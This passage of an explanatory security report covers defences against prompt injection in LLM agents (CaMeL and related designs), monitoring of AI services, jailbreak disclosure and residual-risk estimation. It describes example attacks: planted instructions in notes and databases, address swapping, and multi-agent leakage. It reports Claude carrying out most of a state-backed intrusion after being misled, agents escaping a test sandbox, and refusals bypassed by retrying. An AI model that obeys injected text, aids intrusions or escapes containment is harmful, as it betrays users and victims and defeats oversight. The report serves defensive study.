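*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is based on a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that enforce this to different degrees.

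| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email |
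| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about their own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads untrusted text | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify the data that the program handles |
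| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a query | Influence the query, but not how the model words the results |

The map-reduce design suits the recruiter whose applicant hid an instruction in a CV. A separate model scores each CV and can return only a number. The hidden instruction might raise that applicant's score, but it cannot lower anyone else's or make the system send an email. The recruiter still has to interview the applicant to find out whether the score was deserved.

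Each design gives up some of what makes agents useful. The developer of an action selector for organising files would have to write every command in advance, and the selector would lose most of the model's ability to understand vague requests. An agent that queries a database without seeing the results cannot judge whether they answer the question. Committing to a plan in advance gives little protection if the planned actions are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that plans only to find and move files, which an attacker might still trick into copying private files to a public drive.

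They think general-purpose agents that depend on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, where the developer knows which actions the agent needs.

### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is an attempt to give a fairly general agent such guarantees. It builds on an idea in Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes one of the paper's examples. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

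**The plan.** The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
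```

Ordinary software called an interpreter carries out these steps. For the second and third, it gives the notes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer in a set format, such as an email address. The interpreter stores each answer under the name in the program, and the planning model doesn't see the answers.

The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels. Bob's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.

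The interpreter runs a short piece of code, called a security policy, before each use of a tool. The policy for sending email might require that the recipient is on a list of trusted contacts or is already allowed to read the attachment. If not, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker edits the notes to include an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. Separating the two models is enough to stop this attack. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for sending email. The planning model never reads the instruction, and the program it wrote has no step that forwards the inbox.

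A subtler attacker might replace Bob's address with their own. The program would run as planned and send the document to the attacker. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, and Willison admits this flaw in the original proposal. CaMeL's policy check blocks this attack because the new address came from the notes and its owner isn't allowed to read the document.

The check cannot confirm that Bob's real address is genuine, since that also came from the notes. If Bob is not already a trusted contact, the user has to approve the email, and the protection depends on whether the user looks at the address. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start approving them automatically. The attacker could also change the name of the document, so that Bob receives the wrong file. If Bob is allowed to read that file too, a policy that checks only whether recipients have permission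 to read a file will allow the email.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the agent's plan, and its policies limit where data can go. Text can still do harm within those limits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a plan with many branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice to lead the agent down a branch that ends on a malicious website. The paper tests two extra checks against this kind of deception, and its attacks got past both.

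Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in a document. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built a rival system and attacked it 1,296 times. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had changed the file. CaMeL's developers met the same problem and consider it outside their system's scope. A system that tracks only where data came from cannot tell a real bill from a false one in the same file. If it blocks all bill payments, the agent cannot do the task.

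Data can also leak without being sent directly. If a program sends a harmless email only when an account balance is above a certain amount, anyone who sees the email can infer that the balance is above that amount. CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found indirect versions that its labels miss. They wrote their own system in a language designed for mathematical proof and proved that its labels prevent this kind of leak, with some exceptions, such as what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its developers have called for one.

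CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes some rules hard to express, such as one requiring an agent to resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before the agent starts. If the plan breaks a rule, the extension returns an example of the violation, and the planning model tries again.

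#### Agents that pass work to each other

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed this with three agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. A coordinator asked a second agent for information about job applicants from a database, summarised it, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data and followed their original plans. But the coordinator put the summary inside its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

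The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that a planning model never sees data from an untrusted source. After this change, none of the attacks in the team's tests succeeded. Stuxnet's makers relied on a similar weakness, which was that people trusted files from colleagues and suppliers they knew. Once staff had accepted the file, isolating the plant could not protect it.

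### Benchmark scores and costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack, banking and travel, along with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. A revised version of the CaMeL paper (Debenedetti et al.) reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

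Other teams have found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which tests a competing defence of the same name, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with its policy checks off, but only 37.5% with either model when the checks were on, because the policies ruled out many of the tasks.

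These results may understate what CaMeL can do, because they come from competitors who had little reason to tune it carefully, used different models and had to adapt the software. Peters-Gill and colleagues are less likely to have tested it unfairly, since their team includes one of CaMeL's developers. On a different benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, they found that giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They had not switched on any policies, and doing so would probably have lowered the success rate further. The smaller loss for stronger models is encouraging because it suggests that weak planning causes part of the loss.

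Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured attacks in their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5. These results don't establish that new models can do without isolation, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and adaptive ones often do better. CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for using it, because the quarantined model has no tools to carry out an attacker's instructions, however cleverly they are worded.

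CaMeL also makes agents slower and more expensive. *CapLite* (2026) and *ToolFence* (2026), which each propose a competing defence, measured this overhead on AgentDojo, and Foerster and colleagues measured it for agents that operate a computer.

| Measurement | Undefended agent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task, in *CapLite* | 28,000 | 93,700 |
| Time per task, in *ToolFence* | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |
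| Tokens for computer use, relative to an undefended agent | 1 | 1.88 |

A wait of more than a minute matters little for a report that runs overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for an answer. Much of the overhead seems to depend on the design. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent, and completed about as many tasks under attack as CaMeL. *SPIDES* (2026), an isolation system for agents that browse the web, cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice the cost of running without protection.

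Someone also has to write and update the policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They suggest letting low-risk actions through after a basic check, so that users approve only the more dangerous ones. This would reduce interruptions, but the organisation would have to decide correctly which actions are low-risk.

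### When the user is the attacker

Isolation protects a user from other people's attacks, and most of these designs assume that the user's request is honest. CaMeL's planning model follows that request, so if a user asks for a program that steals passwords and gets around the model's refusal, the plan may contain the steps the user wants. An honest user's request can also be dangerous, because people paste in text from websites without reading it. Tallam and Miller recommend screening the first prompt as well, but screening again depends on recognising an attack.

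Isolation helps against a dishonest user when the harm is an action inside the developer's own system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a restaurant booking assistant whose user asks to see other customers' allergies. If the assistant can open only that user's records, it cannot reveal anyone else's, even if the user talks it into trying. This is the same principle as dropping privileges to those of the person who wrote the text.

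When the answer itself is harmful, isolation has no later action to block. A chatbot with no tools, private data or internet connection can still explain how to make a weapon if its training included the information, and isolation could prevent this harm only by keeping the answer from the user. Refusal training, classifiers and leaving dangerous material out of training therefore remain the main protections against jailbreaks of this kind. Meta likewise warns that its Rule of Two does not address the help an agent might give an attacker.

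### The flexibility that agents lose

A controller loses little from isolation, because its job is the same every day and its owner knows which messages it needs. Agents lose more, because people buy them for jobs they can't specify in advance. For example, an agent that has to plan before it reads can't change the plan when an email contains something unexpected.

The loss is clearest in the work by Foerster and colleagues on computer use. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt, and 62 when it could try up to five times and someone picked out a successful attempt. The plans were also far longer, with about 41 tool calls compared with five in AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many things that might appear on the screen. The team still found the results surprisingly good, since researchers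 had expected an agent that could not see the screen while planning to be almost useless.

Developers can relax the isolation where a task requires it. SPIDES hides web content from the planning agent but lets it inspect a hidden value. Agents did this between one and three times per task on average, so they evidently often needed to read the hidden text. The system by Garby and colleagues lets a plan mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. The system completed more tasks with this option, but both successful attacks depended on it.

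Isolation is easiest to justify where the possible actions are few and a mistake would be serious, as with payments. An agent that does open-ended research may need more freedom to read sources and change its plans. If so, its developer can keep private data away from it instead.

### A component that can work on the barrier

Unlike an old controller, a capable agent might look for a way through the barrier around it, either because an attacker has told it to or because getting through would help it finish its task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

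CaMeL assumes that an attacker may control the quarantined model, but it trusts the planning model because that model receives only the user's request. It was not designed for a planning model that pursues its own aim, which could write a harmful plan without any prompt injection. CaMeL's policies would still limit what such a model could do, provided they covered every dangerous tool and had no mistakes for it to exploit. Garby and colleagues designed their system so that even a completely compromised planner can do only what its tools allow, as long as it cannot mark untrusted data as trusted.

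The barrier around an agent is mostly ordinary software, so its owner can patch it, unlike the model's susceptibility to prompt injection. But the agent may find a flaw before the owner does, and more capable models are better at finding flaws. Removing a connection is safer than relying on software to guard it, and a one-way link is safer than a firewall for the same reason. Neither measure protects against harm from work that people deliberately take out. If an agent writes a program in a sealed environment and an engineer installs it elsewhere, the engineer carries any harmful code in it across the barrier. Stuxnet probably entered Natanz in a similar way.

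## Monitoring and response: noticing attacks in time

Barriers around a component can fail, so its owner also needs to monitor it, which means recording and examining activity to notice attacks and respond to them. Monitoring works well for controllers because their traffic hardly changes from day to day. A chat service is harder to monitor because attacks are rare among millions of varied conversations and most alarms are false. The developer of a hosted model can usually respond to a known attack faster than a factory owner can, but in several documented cases the attackers had stolen data before the developer found out.

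### Listening to a controller

The water company's old controller receives the same few kinds of message every day. The operators' screen requests the water level every second, and now and then someone changes the set point. A monitoring computer can learn this pattern from a few weeks of traffic. After that it raises an alarm when something new appears, such as a message from an unfamiliar device or a command to stop the program, even if nobody has described the attack to it in advance.

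Listening to network traffic does not disturb the process. The network switch sends the monitoring computer a copy of every message, and the computer sends nothing back. By contrast, a security scanner can crash some old controllers by sending them messages they weren't designed to handle.

The method can miss attacks and raise false alarms. If an intruder is already active during the learning period, the computer will treat their messages as normal. A contractor with a new laptop sets off the same alarm as an attacker, so whoever receives the alarm has to know about the visit. An intruder who takes over the operators' screen is harder to detect, because the messages come from a familiar device. The group that disrupted American controllers in 2026 used the makers' programming software, so its commands were genuine, but they came from rented servers that would not normally contact a pumping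 station. A monitoring computer would probably have detected this, if the site had one.

### How quickly plants notice intruders

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, surveys industrial security staff every year. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Faster at Detecting OT Incidents, but Response Still Lacking* reports that in 2024 roughly 60% of respondents could detect a break-in within 24 hours. Five years earlier, the same share had reported taking two to seven days. For 2025, SANS put the share of incidents detected within 24 hours at 49%. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives 41% for 2026 and calls it the first slowdown since SANS began tracking detection.

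The decline may have started a year earlier. Zorz puts the 2025 figure at more than half, which conflicts with the 49% that SANS published at the time. The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the later ones, because it seems to describe what respondents thought they could do rather than what happened in incidents. All the figures probably make the industry look better than it is, because surveys can't count intrusions that nobody noticed.

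Tools made for monitoring industrial networks detected 38% of the incidents in the 2026 survey, more than any other method, but 43% of respondents said budget was the main obstacle to expanding them. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 13% claimed they could see every stage of an attack across their office and plant networks. Misuse of logins that work on both networks was one of the two most common kinds of incident. An intruder with a real employee's password can look like that employee, which weakens the main advantage of monitoring a plant.

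### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

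Axelsson then considers a small office network that records a million events a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in about 20 of those records. If a detector catches every trace and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to alarms that were so rarely real.

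A chat service faces worse odds. Suppose it handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, which is also the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged in their trial. The share of alarms that are real is:

true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 99 ÷ (99 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

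If each alarm took five minutes to check, more than 50 people would have to work full time to find those 99 conversations. The table shows that improving the detector helps only if it reduces false alarms.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
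| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.005% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.0005% | 99 | 50 | 66% |

By contrast, a conversation that raises no alarm is very reassuring in this example, since only about one in 10 million of them is malicious. A real service could rely on this less, because attackers try to avoid detection and a 99% catch rate against them is optimistic.

A rate of 2% is tolerable when the detector only blocks an answer, since a mistake deprives the user of only one reply. It's too low to justify serious steps such as closing an account or reporting someone to the police, so a service needs more evidence before taking them.

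### Judging accounts instead of messages

An operator can get more evidence by waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", under which the operator waits for a while before acting on a signal. A chat service can do something similar by adding up the alarms on each account.

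Suppose the 10 million conversations come from two million accounts with five each, and ten attackers produce the 100 malicious ones. The service reviews an account only after three alarms in one day. If false alarms were spread randomly across users, an ordinary user would almost never reach three, while all ten attackers almost certainly would.

But false alarms tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If 1,000 of the accounts belonged to biologists whose harmless conversations set off the detector a fifth of the time, about 58 of them would reach three alarms on a given day. The service would then have 68 accounts to review, and about 15% of them would belong to attackers. This is still far better than 2%, and a small team could examine 68 accounts properly. Once reviewers had checked a biologist's account, they could consider what they found the next time it was flagged.

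An attack is often easiest to notice while someone is developing it. Searches for a jailbreak, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, set off the classifiers many times before they succeed, so UK AISI recommends watching for suspicious patterns across traffic. Attackers can spread their work over many accounts to avoid detection, but this takes effort, and similar requests from related accounts may still reveal a pattern.

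A company that builds a product on a model can monitor what the model does as well as what it reads. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early. Monitoring works best for an agent with a narrow job. If a recruiter's assistant only reads CVs and saves scores, an attempt to send an email stands out as clearly as a strange command to a controller. An agent that does whatever its user asks has no regular pattern of activity, so an attack is harder to spot.

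People can review only a small part of what a large service flags. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so its staff can hardly have reviewed each one (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. These figures cover bans for every reason, including use from unsupported countries, so they do not show how well Anthropic detects jailbreaks. The count of reversals also omits mistaken bans that users never appealed.

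### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of account monitoring also shows its limits. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Its operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work.

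The operators persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so checking requests one at a time gave little evidence of an attack. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type them.

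Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Claude had collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value to the attackers. In one example, it also created a hidden account that the attackers could use to get back in.

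Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Banning the group's accounts stopped it from using Claude but could not block the route into a victim's network or recover the stolen data, so warning the victims mattered at least as much. Claude's unreliability also hindered the attackers, since it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, but this is not a dependable safeguard.

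The detection succeeded in stopping Claude from contributing further. Its speed is unknown because Anthropic did not publish a start date. The company has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun work on systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

#### Attacks measured in hours

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so the owner's history could have been misleading. A sudden change in the key's use, however, might have raised suspicion.

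Other attacks would have ended before a daily review. One intruder at a software company went from first access to mass data theft within hours. Another took about three hours to turn a single stolen login token into full control of a victim's cloud systems. In a third case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

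Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not evidence of how often its monitoring succeeds or how much harm an average attacker does before detection. But they show that a developer who wants to prevent data theft may need to act within minutes. Automatic suspension is fast enough, but with so many false alarms it would also interrupt honest customers, including security engineers whose work resembles an attack. A temporary hold on the riskiest actions would be a sensible compromise because a false alarm would disrupt the customer less.

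### Rapid response

A developer can also use a detected jailbreak to stop similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly rather than looking for a perfect defence.

The method starts with a single successful jailbreak. Another language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes up to 1,000 variations that apply the same approach to other harmful requests. The developer then trains a classifier on the variations, together with harmless prompts, so that it recognises the approach and not just the original wording.

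Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of attacks of those kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. The team also tried altered versions that the classifier had not seen, such as harmful requests in Morse code when it had learned from other codes. The success rate of these altered attacks fell by a factor of more than 15, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests.

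When the classifier trained only on the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests. With the full set of variations, about 1.3% succeeded.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers had prepared the altered attacks in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design jailbreaks to exploit it, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues make this a serious concern. The researchers also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, for example with a slower, more thorough check. The developer cannot learn from a jailbreak that the check misses.

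Attackers can also automate their work. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage in a 2026 report, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite it until they no longer did. If attackers did the same with jailbreaks, each fix would stop working sooner.

#### From experiment to practice

Developers now work in much this way. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5. The Miami Herald reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the classifier before the model returned, and that blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

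In June 2026 NIST recommended continuous monitoring and updating in place of a "one and done" approach. It advised organisations to search for new attacks, update their defences, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if, an exploit occurs". NIST based this advice on Vassilev's theorem, but the record of successful attacks supports it better. Vassilev aims to make finding a new jailbreak cost more than attackers can afford. That is more realistic than trying to eliminate jailbreaks, but it depends on defenders continuing to pay for the work.

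### Reports from outside

Monitoring misses some jailbreaks, so developers also need reports from people who find them. Software companies have long handled reports of flaws through coordinated disclosure. A researcher tells the company about a flaw and keeps it secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the company prepares a fix. The researcher can then publish. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has helped arrange this when a flaw affects several companies.

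Researchers who find jailbreaks have fewer options. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave complain that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report them. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But researchers have to be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which bars them from discussing a jailbreak elsewhere without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the weakness. It is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

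Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, but these don't let users explain how a jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

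In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides and received only an automatic reply. The report included screenshots with partly redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. The company may have investigated without answering, but a researcher who gets no further reply can't tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages some developers from replying, because a record of the report could later help someone prove negligence.

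Anthropic's newer programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is more open, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's intervention, and want similar programmes for other dangers.

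Both critics have a personal interest in the matter. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks independently, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They know the obstacles well from experience, but that experience may also lead them to underrate the companies' reasons for secrecy. One such reason is that a published jailbreak may work again in new wording, or on another company's model, after the first developer has blocked it, whereas a published software flaw is fairly harmless to people who have installed the patch.

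The two authors partly accept this concern. They would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports all year, alert every affected developer and publish statistics on how long repairs take. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers can choose whether to respond.

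A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves. The present arrangement still seems worse, because a researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak and has nowhere to report it may post it on social media or sell it, and the developer might learn about it only after someone has used it.

### Repairing a model and a controller

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, so the new classifier was ready within 19 days. That period includes the government's review, so the technical work may have taken much less time.

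Protections can take much longer to reach a factory. After Claroty reported the shared key in Rockwell's controllers, well over a year passed before a proxy was available for CompactLogix models. Owners then had to obtain the device and install it at each site.

Neither the classifier nor the proxy is a true patch. Some protections for controllers are also quick, since an engineer on site can turn the mode switch in seconds. The lasting difference is that a hosted model's developer makes one change for everybody, while a controller's maker depends on thousands of owners to act, some of whom never hear about the flaw.

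A chat service can also respond to an attack in progress more easily, because it can suspend one account without interrupting other users. A water company that disconnects a controller may have to run the pumps by hand. Only 15% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey said they could safely run critical processes manually for more than 48 hours, and another 40% did not know. Muncaster reports that 72% of incidents caused downtime and that one shutdown lasted a year.

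Recovery can be slow even when detection is fast. Hoffman notes in *Don't Just Detect, Restore* that almost 20% of industrial incidents in the 2025 survey took more than a month to put right. Practice seems to help. According to Zorz, 46% of organisations that test recovery plans covering plant systems every year expected to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies may both test more and recover faster for other reasons. Plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the process by hand, are required to attend only 58% of exercises.

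### Harm that monitoring cannot prevent

Monitoring helps little when the first successful attack does all the damage. If a model gives someone a working method for making a weapon, they keep it even if the developer closes their account a minute later. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases. Monitoring is more useful when an attacker needs the model's help over many exchanges, as the espionage group did, because the developer can interrupt the work.

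Keeping a useful record of conversations also reduces users' privacy. The log of a controller's commands reveals little about anyone, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If a service keeps full conversations in case of an attack, thieves could steal them and governments could demand them. Anthropic already receives official requests for users' data, and some may cover the content of conversations. A service can reduce the risk by deleting ordinary conversations early and keeping the full text only of those that trigger an alert, but reviewers would then lose earlier, innocent-looking messages that might explain a later one.

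None of these measures works for an open-weight model on a private computer, because the developer receives no messages from it and so cannot count alarms or close an account. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack that used a jailbroken model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases many of its models' weights. *IA autônoma invadiu operadora de telecomunicações na Europa por 2 semanas* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) reports that researchers found the agent's working folder open on the internet. If the attacker used a hosted copy of the model, its provider had a chance to notice the activity, but if the copy was private, only the victims' monitoring or a mistake by the attacker could have revealed it.

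## Residual risk: measuring it and deciding who may accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protections are in place. Security standards expect whoever decides whether to accept it to understand the risk and take responsibility for it. Both are harder with language models than with controllers. A jailbreak that fails 999 times in 1,000 may still be likely to work after enough attempts, and it can do more damage as models improve. Much of that damage would fall on people who had no say in accepting the risk.

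### A signature with an end date

NIST's glossary defines residual risk as the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it very similarly, and describes risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk. Under ISO 27001, its information security standard, every risk has an owner who must approve any residual risk.

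US federal agencies follow a more formal procedure. Before a computer system goes into service, a senior official reviews the security plan, the test results and a list of weaknesses that staff still have to fix, then signs or refuses an authorisation. Others may prepare the decision, but the official can't delegate the signature. The authorisation ends on a stated date, unless the agency monitors the system closely enough to keep the decision under constant review.

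The water company could write a similar acceptance for its old controller. The gateway blocks the stop command, but an intruder who takes over the operators' screen could still wear out the pump. The operations director might accept that risk for two years, until the company replaces the controller, on condition that the site keeps a spare pump. If someone finds a way round the gateway before then, the director has to decide again. The company would run the same risk without a signed acceptance, but perhaps nobody would have thought about it.

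A risk acceptance for a language model should expire much sooner than one for another unpatchable component, because someone may find a new jailbreak at any time. It is also harder to write, since the owner has to say which attackers the safeguards can stop, how likely the others are to succeed, and what they would gain.

### Stating the attacker

Each security level in the IEC 62443 standards describes the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

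| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, knowledge of industrial systems and high motivation |

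The water company might choose level 2 for the tank and level 3 for the emergency shutdown. Whoever approves level 2 for the tank accepts that a hostile state's specialists could probably get in. But a system meets a level by having the security features the standard lists for that level, so a plant can meet level 3 without anyone having attacked it.

Developers of language models have the opposite problem, because they have plenty of attack results but no agreed levels. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has a definition that could help. It defines a "novice" as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, which is close to the attacker in level 2. The experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who test safeguards are closer to level 3 or 4.

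### Small chances and many attempts

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99.9% of attacks, so each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives 2% for 20 attempts and 63% for 1,000. A program that tries once a minute makes 1,000 attempts in less than 17 hours.

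| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting the number of attempts to a tenth has almost the same effect as making the filter ten times better. A developer that can't improve its filter may still be able to slow down suspicious users or close their accounts. This works only if banned users can't easily open new accounts, so identity checks can be as valuable as a better filter.

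Limiting each user's attempts does less to reduce the total risk. If 1,000 people each make 20 attempts, and each person has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, about 20 of them will probably succeed. For a danger such as a biological weapon, where a single success could be a catastrophe, the developer has to consider everyone's attempts together.

### When attempts are not independent

The calculation works best when chance decides whether each attempt succeeds. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer a program, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal.

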